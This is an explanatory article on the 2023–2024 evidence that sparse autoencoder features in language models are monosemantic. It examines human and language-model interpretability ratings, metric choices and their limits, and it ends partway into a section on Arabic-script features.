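# Evidence offered in 2023–2024 that sparse autoencoder features are monosemantic

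## What does it mean to call a sparse autoencoder feature monosemantic?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand, called features. In 2023 and 2024, several papers argued that these features are largely monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one concept, whereas a model's own neurons often respond to several. The two central papers are from the AI company Anthropic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a tiny model built for the purpose, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

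Whether the evidence from 2023–2024 supports calling sparse autoencoder features monosemantic depends on what "monosemantic" means. As recently as July 2026, *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński) found no consensus on how to define or measure monosemanticity.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. At each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations. In some layers, each number belongs to a unit called a neuron, which "fires" when its number is above zero. The 2023 model has one layer of 512 neurons, so that layer's activations at each token are a point in 512-dimensional space.

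Looking at which text makes each neuron fire is usually a poor way to understand such a layer, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the 2023 model fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A neuron in Inception v1, an older image model, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. When one is active, its activity alone doesn't show which of its triggers is present.

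The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to several concepts is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. Because these directions overlap a little, one active concept looks like faint activity in others. This interference stays low if each concept is rare, since few are then active together. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to fit five concepts into two dimensions. It kept only two when the concepts were common, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. A neuron is one axis of such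 a space, and many concepts' directions point partly along it, so the neuron fires for all of them.

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is a hypothesis about its cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post, defends this distinction at length. The hypothesis may not cover every case, since Bricken and colleagues trained models so sparse that superposition could not occur and still found polysemantic neurons. To show why, they imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better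 predictions. After this, the group stopped redesigning models and began decomposing the activations of trained ones.

### The autoencoder and its loss

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the list of $n$ activations at one token. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}$ of feature activations, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

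The first equation is the encoder. $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is the number of features. $\mathbf{b}_e$ is a list of $m$ learned offsets, and $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a list of $n$ offsets that the autoencoder subtracts from its input and adds back to its output. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second equation is the decoder. $W_d$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and its column $i$, which has length 1, is the direction of feature $i$. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is active, plus $\mathbf{b}_d$. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary (the full set of features from one autoencoder) with $m$ = 4,096. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features.

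Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1\Big)$$

$X$ is the collection of training examples and $|X|$ their number, about 8 billion in the 2023 work. The term $\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2$ is the squared reconstruction error. The L1 penalty $\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the feature activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. A feature that is on costs something, so training leaves it on only where it improves the reconstruction by enough to pay for itself, and most features are off at most tokens. (Templeton and colleagues let the directions vary in length and multiply each feature's penalty by that length. Otherwise the autoencoder could dodge the penalty with tiny activations and very long directions.)

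A feature's row of $W_e$ and its offset therefore determine when it fires, and its column of $W_d$ determines what it adds when it does. In a replication published alongside the 2023 paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the row and the column, where 1 would mean the same direction. So evidence about when a feature fires is not automatically evidence about what it adds.

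The loss $\mathcal{L}$ has no term for meaning. Researchers hope that sparse features will be meaningful, but the sparsity penalty sometimes favors features that mix concepts. Suppose that French text and legal text each have a direction, at right angles, and that both are present at strength 1. Two separate features reconstruct this activity at a penalty of 2λ. A single feature for "French legal text", pointing along the diagonal with activation √2, reconstructs it equally well at a penalty of 1.41λ. *C²R* (2026) includes a proof, for a two-feature case, that the L1 penalty favors mixed solutions of this kind over the clean one when reconstruction is equal. It proves the same for TopK, a common alternative that keeps only the strongest few features per token. The preference for sparsity can also split one concept into fragments. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for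 Interpretability and Control* (2024), autoencoders split a single two-valued attribute into ten or more features with no clear meaning, and similar features appeared again with new random seeds and new training data.

Researchers have to test for monosemanticity after training because the training loss doesn't measure it directly. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic call the loss "only a proxy" for interpretability. Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, found none that satisfied them, and relied partly on inspecting features by eye.

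### Specificity, sensitivity and causal effect

For each feature they examined closely, Bricken and colleagues tried to establish that the concept is usually present when the feature is on (specificity), that the feature is usually on when the concept is present (sensitivity), and that the feature changes the model's output in a way that fits the concept (causal effect). They also checked that no single neuron matched the feature and that a similar feature appeared in a second model trained from a different random start. They tested causal effect because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, so a feature might track a pattern in the text that the model never uses. To rule that out, they calculated which next tokens the feature makes more likely, examined how the predictions changed when they removed it, and held it at a high value while the model generated text.

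Of these, they took the most care to show specificity, because polysemanticity typically means firing on clearly unrelated things. Templeton and colleagues set out to show that their first example features were specific and influenced the model's behaviour, and reported that sensitivity was harder to quantify.

"Specificity" is an awkward term because it already has a different meaning in statistics. The two meanings can differ widely, as in an invented example where 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens belong to some concept and a feature fires on 800 tokens, 720 of them in the concept.

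| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Concept absent | 80 | 998,920 | 999,000 |
| Total | 800 | 999,200 | 1,000,000 |

Interpretability papers use "specificity" for the share of tokens activating the feature that contain the concept, here 720 out of 800, or 90%. Statisticians call this precision. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of tokens containing the concept that activate the feature, here 720 out of 1,000, or 72%. In statistics, specificity is the share of concept-free tokens on which the feature does not fire, here 998,920 out of 999,000, or 99.99%.

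Statistical specificity is nearly useless for a rare concept. If the feature fires on 8,000 tokens and still only 720 of them belong to the concept, its precision is 9%. But its statistical specificity is 99.3%, because almost every token in the sample lacks the concept and the feature fires on very few of those. A feature that never fired would score 100%. Most concepts worth finding in a language model are rare, so precision is the right measure, and "high specificity" in this literature is best read as a claim about precision.

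Precision has a weakness too, because it depends on the text and on what counts as firing. If the original feature kept the same rates of hits and false alarms on text where the concept is ten times rarer, its precision would fall from 90% to about 47%. The table counts any activation above zero as firing, but activations vary in strength, and Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when only their strongest activations are checked.

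### Four claims of different strength

"Sparse autoencoder features are monosemantic" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that some features are monosemantic. A few well-studied cases are enough to support it, and it is legitimate to choose easy ones. Bricken and colleagues present their detailed case studies as an "existence proof" and say they cherry-picked the features for ease of analysis. Templeton and colleagues likewise say that their first four examples are meant only to show that interpretable features exist.

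The next claim is that features are more monosemantic than neurons, which Bricken and colleagues call the most important claim of their paper. Case studies can illustrate it, but establishing it in general requires samples of both features and neurons, chosen without regard to how monosemantic they look and scored in the same way. Because neurons are so polysemantic, the claim could be true even if most features were polysemantic too.

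A stronger claim is that the typical feature is monosemantic. Showing this requires a random sample of features and an absolute standard for passing. Bricken and colleagues argue that the typical feature is *interpretable*, which is a different claim, because a person can find a clear pattern in a feature that also fires, more weakly, on something else. They also say their features are probably not completely monosemantic, because some polysemanticity may be hidden at low activations.

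The strongest claim is that the dictionary captures the units the model actually computes with. Perfect specificity, sensitivity and causal effect for every feature would not establish this, because a different dictionary might do equally well. Bricken and colleagues say they are "agnostic" about the claim, though they take some encouragement from the fact that similar features recur across models. Templeton and colleagues do not believe they found anywhere near all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) later argued against the claim directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

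### How big is one concept?

All four claims assume that somebody can tell one concept from two. Elhage and colleagues could not find a satisfactory definition that treats cat and car as two concepts and "cat or car" as a mixture. If any function of the input counts as a concept, the mixture counts too. If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes anything a model has discovered and people have not. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Formal treatments tend to have the same problem. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines monosemanticity as a mapping in which no two concepts share a unit, but this is precise only if the list of concepts is already given.

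*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on commas, periods and question marks. Whether it has one meaning or three depends on whether the concept is punctuation or each individual mark. English has a word for the group and none for cat faces together with car fronts, but that is a fact about English and doesn't settle the question. The number of features for a concept also depends on the size of the dictionary. As Bricken and colleagues went from 512 features to 4,096 and then 16,384, the number devoted to base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols) rose from one to three to many more, which they call feature splitting. One of the three seemed at first to follow no rule, but it turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

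A feature can look meaningless or polysemantic to an observer who lacks the right concept. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a direction in a model that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. A researcher who knew little thermodynamics would call the direction polysemantic.

Some later scores are designed to work without this observer, at least for images. The score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a separate image model to measure how similar a feature's activating images are. Filus and Pokuciński found that the result depends heavily on which image model is used. CLIP, which places all images fairly close together, gives consistently higher scores than DINOv3, which spreads them out. Their own score, based on which other features fire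 on the same images, sometimes ranks features differently. For example, the two scores gave opposite rankings to a feature that mixed islands with musical instruments and one that mixed animals, textures, boats and food.

For language models, a person or another model usually writes the label, and much of the freedom is in choosing it. Templeton and colleagues describe a "transit infrastructure" feature that fires on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, and weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. A broader label would cover more of these. Broadening a label can never lower precision, since the new label still covers every token the old one did, and a feature labelled "text" has 100% precision. But broadening can lower recall. If a wider label covers all 800 tokens on which the invented feature fires, but applies to 10,000 tokens in the sample,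 precision rises from 90% to 100% and recall drops from 72% to 8%.

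## How interpretable did human raters and language models judge typical features to be?

A feature's label is a guess about what makes it activate. In 2023 and 2024, researchers assessed typical features mainly by asking people and language models how accurate these guesses were. The main studies all found features easier to explain than neurons. How interpretable the typical feature is in absolute terms is much less settled, because the scores depend on who rated the features, what the raters saw and which features counted as typical.

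### One annotator and a 14-point scale

Bricken and colleagues trusted no metric more than human judgment, so they had one person blindly score features and neurons from their one-layer model. The annotator, Adam Jermyn, had designed the scoring rubric with Nick Turner and was one of the three people who did most of the writing for the paper.

The rating covered each unit's whole range of activations, from barely active to the highest observed. Bricken's team cut this range into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. Jermyn separately scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, about 2.5 per unit. Under the rubric, he first formed an interpretation using both the text that activates the unit at every strength and the next tokens that the unit makes more likely. He then gave points on five items.

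| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted next tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their effects differ clearly in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The items' maximum scores add up to 15, but the highest possible total is 14, because full marks for the promoted tokens leave nothing for the fourth item to assess. The median feature interval scored 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective.

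They read the median of 12 as a confident, specific and consistent hypothesis that also made sense of the promoted tokens. A total of 12 doesn't guarantee all of that. Here are three invented intervals that each reach it:

| | Confidence | Activating tokens | Promoted tokens | Separation | Specificity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague label | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Patchy firing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
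| Odd output | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

A median total score doesn't distinguish between three kinds of feature that matter differently for monosemanticity. The first has a label so broad that everything fits it. The second has a precise label, but a fair number of its activating tokens don't match. The third fires exactly as its label predicts but mostly promotes tokens unrelated to the label. The second is the most worrying, since the tokens that don't match might belong to another concept.

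An interval that scores 12 must have at least 3 out of 5 for its activating tokens, because the other four items can add at most 9 points. The threshold of 8 is weaker. An interval could score 9, and so pass as quite interpretable, even if none of its activating tokens fit the label, provided that the annotator was confident of a specific label and the promoted tokens matched it. This could plausibly happen among the weak activations of a feature whose strong activations are easy to understand.

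The same arithmetic shows why 412 intervals are not 412 independent observations. As the rubric is worded, only the item on activating tokens concerns the interval itself. The others concern the interpretation and the promoted tokens, which all of a unit's intervals share. If two intervals from the same unit have scores with correlation $r$, and each unit supplies $m$ intervals on average, then $n$ intervals carry about as much information as

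$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With $n$ = 412 and $m$ = 2.54, a correlation of 0.5 gives about 233, and a correlation of 1 gives 162, the number of units. Those units also include the neurons. None of this threatens a gap as large as 12 against 0. It does limit how precisely the data can pin down the level for features, or the share of features that do badly.

Sampling evenly across the activation range gives the weakest eleventh of the range the same weight as the strongest, however many tokens fall in each. This is much better than looking only at top examples, and it let Bricken and colleagues discover that stronger intervals matched the interpretations better than weaker ones. But if 90% of a feature's firings were in the lowest interval, that interval would still determine only about 9% of the feature's rating. The median of 12 therefore describes a typical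 part of a feature's range rather than a typical firing.

### Which features counted as typical

Before any rating, Bricken and colleagues set aside 460 of the 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were "dead", meaning they never fired in 100 million examples. The other 292 fired less than once in a million examples and had other unusual properties. Bricken's team suspected that these 292 were an artifact of training the autoencoder, and reported that almost none of them were interpretable.

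Excluding features that never fire seems reasonable, since there is nothing to interpret. The case for excluding the 292 is weaker, because the autoencoder learned them and they do fire. Still, the effect on the reported median is probably small. Even if all 460 excluded features had scored 0, the median of the full dictionary would be the score at about the 44th percentile of the remaining 3,636, which is unlikely to be far below the reported median.

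Exclusions matter more in larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in their autoencoder with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. Because most features in the largest dictionary are dead, "the typical feature" there can only mean the typical feature among the roughly 12 million that fire.

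### What blinding could and couldn't do

Blinding mattered because Jermyn had a stake in the result, but it may not have hidden much from him. Features fire less often than neurons. In the random text that Bricken and colleagues used for a related experiment, the average feature was at zero on 88% of tokens and the average neuron on 54%. Someone who had spent months looking at both could probably often guess which one he was rating just from the variety of text that activated it.

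With a single annotator, agreement between raters also can't be measured. A second rater might have given the same features an 8, or might have written different labels and still given them a 12. The paper does provide a browser for every feature and neuron, which can sort them randomly, and invites readers to repeat the exercise.

### Ratings from people outside the team

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from more people. They mainly studied circuits, which are sets of features that together produce a particular behavior in a model. They trained autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and wanted to know whether the features in their circuits were understandable.

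Each rater saw the tokens that activated a unit most strongly, then the next tokens whose probabilities changed most when the experimenters removed the unit, and then a series of passages with the activations shaded in blue. The rater wrote a description and rated the unit's interpretability from 0 to 100. (There was also a rating for how complex its meaning was.) The mean interpretability scores were:

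| How the units were chosen | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| 30 with the most effect on subject–verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| 30 with the most effect on a profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Only the random row measures typical features. Its features had a mean score of 52.8 out of 100, which is middling, though 20 points higher than neurons. The 81.5 comes from features selected for their influence on a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. Many of those features detect gendered pronouns and names, which are very easy to describe. Selecting by influence is a good way to choose features for a circuit, but the resulting score is little evidence about the other features in the dictionary.

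Marks and colleagues recruited their raters, whom they call crowdworkers, from a Slack channel of machine-learning researchers interested in AI alignment and safety. They acknowledge that this "certainly influenced our results" and expect that randomly chosen people would have varied more. Their account of the ratings omits how many raters there were, how far they agreed, and whether they knew which units were features.

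| | One-layer model, 2023 | Pythia-70M, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Live features and neurons, excluding the ultra-rare features | Random units, plus the most influential ones for two tasks |
| Raters | One author | Machine-learning researchers, number not given |
| Blinding | Yes | Not stated |
| Agreement between raters | Not measurable with one rater | Not reported |
| Features | Median 12 out of 14 | Mean 52.8 out of 100 (random) |
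| Neurons | Median 0 out of 14 | Mean 32.6 out of 100 (random) |

The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable, because one is a median and the other a mean, the scales measure different things, and the models and autoencoders differ. Even so, the typical feature scored near the top of the scale in the first study and only near the middle in the second, while the typical neuron scored at the bottom in the first and about a third of the way up in the second. Both studies found features easier to interpret than neurons, but their results give little reason to trust the absolute scores in either.

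In their neuron figures, Marks and colleagues count any single axis of a layer's activations as a "neuron", even in layers that have no on-off units. Some of these axes are in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. Templeton and colleagues note that, to a first approximation, the axes of the residual stream have no special status, so there is no reason to expect any one of them to mean anything. A feature can therefore outscore one of these axes more easily than it can outscore a neuron in the narrower sense.

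### Explain, then predict

Reading examples by hand is slow, so the 2023 rating covered only 162 units. To cover more features, Bricken and colleagues used automated interpretability, following Steven Bills and colleagues. A language model writes an explanation of a feature, and the same model then predicts the feature's activations from that explanation alone.

In the first step, Claude 2 wrote a short explanation of the feature, with instructions not to list specific tokens. It was given 49 short pieces of text, with the feature's activation at each token rounded to a whole number from 0 to 9. Ten came from the top of the activation range, two from each of 12 lower intervals, and five from random text. The last ten showed the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, but in other contexts. Claude also saw the next tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most, and eight worked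 examples written by people.

In the second step, prediction, Claude started afresh with that explanation and 60 new pieces of text, each nine tokens long, and had to predict the feature's activation on each of the 540 tokens. Six pieces came from the top of the feature's activation range, 24 from lower in the range, and ten from random text. The other 20 contained the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, but out of context. These 20 make the test considerably harder. For example, if a feature fires on "the" only in writing about machine learning, predictions based on the explanation "fires on the word *the*" will be good for the first 30 pieces and bad for these 20.

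The third step scores the predictions with the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two lists:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}\big(R(\mathbf{a}),\,R(\hat{\mathbf{a}})\big)}{\sigma_{R(\mathbf{a})}\;\sigma_{R(\hat{\mathbf{a}})}}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of true activations and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ the list of predictions. $R$ replaces each value with its rank, cov is the covariance and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The score is 1 if the predictions put the tokens in the right order and around 0 if they are unrelated to the true activations. Only the order counts, so predictions of 9, 6, 3, 0 score 1 when the true activations are 4, 3, 2, 0. If Claude predicted the same value for every token, usually 0, the correlation is undefined, and the score was zero by convention.

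Claude did significantly better on features than on neurons. The spread of examples makes this test more informative than the original test by Bills and colleagues, which mixed a unit's strongest examples with random text. For a feature that hardly ever fires on random text, the original test mostly checks whether the predictor can tell a large activation from zero.

Bricken and colleagues describe interim reports in which Hoagy Cunningham applied the method by Bills and colleagues to a six-layer model and, like Anthropic, found features substantially more interpretable than neurons. That work led to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

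### Do the explanations also predict the output?

A second automated test used each feature's logit weights, which measure how much the feature raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Claude saw 100 tokens, half of them random and half strongly promoted by the feature (ranked 10th to 60th). Using the earlier explanation of the feature, Claude had to say which tokens could plausibly come next after the feature fired. It averaged 74% on features and 58% on neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

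If Claude identified the correct answer for some share of tokens and guessed at random on the rest, the 74% accuracy with feature explanations would correspond to identifying 48% of them, and the 58% with neuron explanations to identifying 16%. By this measure, feature explanations were about three times as informative about the output as neuron explanations, but still left about half of the tokens to chance. Some of the shortfall is probably unavoidable, since a random token may happen to be a plausible continuation.

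This result is weaker evidence than a test of whether a meaning inferred from a feature's *input* also predicts its *output*, because Claude had already seen the most strongly promoted tokens when it wrote the explanation. If those were all ways of writing numbers, for example, the explanation could mention numbers and would then pick out the next fifty tokens too. Jermyn's rating has the same problem, because the rubric told him to use the promoted tokens to form an interpretation and then rate how well they fit it. A high score shows that one description can cover both a feature's inputs and its outputs, which is harder than covering one and mostly failed for neurons, but it doesn't show that a meaning inferred from the inputs predicts the outputs.

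### The choice of text changes the score

Half of the 60 pieces of text in the prediction test came from the feature's own activation range. Such pieces are very rare in ordinary text, where most of the features that Bricken and colleagues studied fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million. They describe "importance scoring" as the principled way to correct for this difference, and report the results of applying it.

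Importance scoring gives each random piece of text a weight of 1. A piece from the activation range gets a weight equal to the share of tokens on which the feature fires, multiplied by the share of those firings that fall in the piece's interval. For a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, with a tenth of its firings in each of ten intervals, that weight is 0.00001. The 30 pieces from the feature's range weigh 0.0003 in total and the ten random pieces weigh 10, so the score depends almost entirely on the random pieces, where the feature almost never fires.

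With these weights, many features' scores fell very close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed relatively little. Bricken and colleagues think the weighting is at fault because it favors explanations that say what a feature doesn't fire on and severely penalizes even a small rate of false alarms. They suggest that the neurons' scores fell less because neurons fire more often, so there is more for an explanation to get right.

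That defense is reasonable, but the two scores also measure different things. The unweighted score measures how well an explanation sorts tokens in a sample where the feature fires unusually often. The weighted score comes closer to measuring how well the explanation works on ordinary text, where even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than real cases. The weighted score is more relevant to someone who wants to predict from a feature's label when the feature will fire in practice, but the published advantage of features over neurons comes from the unweighted score.

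Claude sometimes failed to mark off its final explanation, and the program then passed on its entire chain of reasoning, which could give away specific words. This turned out to be harmless, because the long explanations didn't score significantly differently from the short ones. It also happened for 19% of neurons and only 13% of features, so it would have helped neurons more.

### A hundred features from Claude 3 Sonnet

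In 2024, Templeton and colleagues repeated the explain-and-predict test on a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using the stronger Claude 3 Opus to write the explanations and make the predictions. The features again scored significantly higher on average. They also scored higher when Claude 3 Opus rated how well activating text matched a label. The researchers then inspected 50 features and 50 neurons by hand. The neurons seemed much less interpretable and typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

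Unlike the 2023 comparison, in which Bricken's features and neurons both described the same layer's activations, this one took its features and neurons from different places. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoder worked on the residual stream, and the neurons came from the layers that feed into it. Templeton and colleagues used those neurons to check whether the autoencoder was merely rediscovering individual neurons from earlier layers, which would have made it pointless. They found that it wasn't. For 82% of a random subset of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, and the best-matching neurons almost never resembled the features in content.

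A random sample of 100 features is enough to estimate an average for a dictionary of a million or more, because the estimate's precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary. But small samples are bad at finding rare problems. If an inspector looked at 50 random features and found no polysemantic ones, up to about 6% of the dictionary could still be polysemantic, by the usual 95% standard. With 100 features, the limit is about 3%, or 30,000 features in a dictionary of a million.

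Samples were this small because interpreting features was expensive, but the cost soon fell. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built an open-source pipeline and estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of the older model GPT-2 would cost \$1,300 with one open model or \$8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about \$200,000 using earlier methods. With the open model, the cost per feature fell from about 13 cents to about a tenth of a cent. Lower costs allow larger samples, which reduce random error but don't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

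### Neurons are an easy opponent

The strongest evidence in this work supports only a comparative claim, that features are more interpretable than neurons. This result held for a human annotator and two generations of Claude, for a one-layer model and a commercial one, and for raters from outside Anthropic.

The comparison with neurons is weaker evidence about features themselves, because neurons are such a low standard. If 5% of neurons and 40% of features had a single meaning, a test on 100 of each would show a large, statistically significant advantage for features, even though most features would still be polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues also claim that features are "quite interpretable in absolute terms". That claim has to rest on the median of 12 and the subjective threshold of 8 rather than on the comparison, and the middling 52.8 for random features in Pythia-70M is somewhat at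 odds with it.

Comparing features with neurons also can't separate two advantages that features have. Features are supposed to follow the model's own concepts, and they are sparse by design. Sparsity alone may make a unit easier to explain, because there is less to account for when it fires on fewer tokens. Researchers can separate the two advantages by training autoencoders on networks with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings automated scores were similar for trained and random networks.

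### A coherent story can be the wrong one

In all of these ratings, a rater succeeds by finding an explanation that fits, but that explanation might still be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* gives an example in a section whose heading calls the features "highly monosemantic". One feature fires almost only on apostrophes, and any rater would confidently label it "apostrophes", but it doesn't fire on all of them. Two other features also respond to apostrophes in different contexts, one in forms like "they'll" and the other in forms like "don't". The true description of the first feature must be narrower than "apostrophes", and its activating tokens alone don't reveal that description.

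Marks and colleagues noticed a more systematic error. Their raters tended to describe a feature by topic, such as text about politics, and to overlook grammar, such as plural nouns. A plural-noun feature whose examples happened to come from political news would get a plausible but wrong label, and perhaps a good score. This may also help to explain why the features for subject–verb agreement scored lower (62.3) than those for the profession classifier (81.5). The raters also saw the strongest tokens first, which probably didn't help. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming features after such examples gives a false sense of security.

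Ratings can also understate interpretability. A rater who has to get through hundreds of intervals will give low scores to some features that would make sense on a closer look, like the base64 feature that at first seemed to follow no rule.

The explain-and-predict test catches some wrong explanations, because they should lead to wrong predictions on new text. It can't catch an explanation that is wrong only in cases the test doesn't include. If every apostrophe in the 60 test texts appears in a context where the feature activates, "apostrophes" will predict perfectly, even if the feature doesn't activate on apostrophes elsewhere. EleutherAI found that language models and people tend to come up with the same explanation, which suggests that language models are a fair substitute for more expensive human raters. But both work from the same kind of examples and could easily share a mistake,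 so their agreement does little to show that an explanation is correct.

More fundamentally, neither kind of test directly measures whether a unit has *one* meaning. The 2023 rubric has items for confidence, fit and specificity, but none for the number of concepts. A polysemantic unit loses points indirectly, because the rater struggles to find an interpretation that covers all its examples. But if the mixture were easy to spot, the rater could write "cat faces and car fronts", and the examples would fit. In the automated test, a list of two unrelated triggers predicts activations as well as one concept does. The instruction to keep explanations short discourages long lists, but it would hardly prevent a list of two.

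The Alignment Forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* objects to ranking features by how explicable their activations are, because doing so takes monosemanticity for granted. Somebody can accept superposition without believing that every direction has a single meaning that a person can read off from examples. On that view, a low rating may mean that the autoencoder failed to find the right directions, or that it found them and they don't have single meanings. A high rating is less affected by this objection, but it shows only that the particular feature is easy to describe.

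### Starting from concepts that people have already labelled

One way to take away the rater's freedom to invent a story is to fix the concepts beforehand. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for image models. They started with pictures in which people had already marked attributes, such as whether a bird has a striped belly, and looked for features that fire on the pictures with a given attribute. They measured the match with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

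$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The simplest approach picks the single best feature for each attribute. It does poorly if the autoencoder has split an attribute among several features, so Klotz and colleagues also match small groups of features to a single attribute. Their procedure picks the feature that fits best, removes the pictures it covers, and repeats this on the remaining pictures until another feature no longer raises the F1 score. For example, suppose that 100 pictures show a striped belly and that the best feature fires on 60 of them and on nothing else. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75. If a second feature fires on 35 of the remaining 40 and on 5 pictures without stripes, the pair has an F1 of 0.95.

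These groups consistently matched the human annotations better than single features did. This shows that the autoencoder captures the information, but it counts against the idea that one feature corresponds to one human concept. The pair in the example captures stripes very well, although neither feature fires whenever a striped belly is present.

Klotz and colleagues also correct for dictionary size. A larger dictionary offers more candidates for each attribute, so the best match improves even if the features are meaningless. They therefore subtract the score that an autoencoder with random weights achieves by the same search. The same problem affects language models as well as image models. Someone who searches millions of language-model features for the one that best fits "deception" or "sarcasm" will find a better match than in a dictionary of thousands, partly by chance.

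A feature may also match an attribute because the two tend to occur together. If striped birds mostly sit on branches, a branch feature will look like a stripe feature. To check for this, the same team built pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain and a striped belly. A stripe feature should switch on when the stripes appear, while a branch feature should not change. Larger dictionaries tended to match the annotations better but do worse on this test, and moderate sizes gave the best balance.

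That divergence bears on the earlier ratings because Jermyn, the Slack raters and Claude all judged features on natural text, where topic, style and grammar occur together and a label can fit well because of any one of them. The image results show that features can fit human concepts better on natural examples while responding less reliably to the concepts themselves, but they don't show how often this happened with language models. Also, when features are judged against annotated attributes, a feature for something nobody thought to annotate will look like a failure.

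## When a feature fires, is its supposed concept present?

In ratings, a person or a language model decides whether a text fits a label. A program can decide instead for a few concepts that depend only on which characters the text contains. Bricken and colleagues used such programs to check when four of their features fire. Their most detailed check was of a feature for Arabic script, which is used to write Farsi, Urdu and other languages as well as Arabic. They chose these four features because the concepts were easy to check, so the results don't show how a typical feature behaves.

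### Scoring text for Arabic script

To decide whether a token belongs to a concept, Bricken and colleagues computed a score that they call a proxy. For a string $s$ of one or more tokens, it is

$$\text{score}(s)=\ln\frac{P(s\mid\text{concept})}{P(s)}$$

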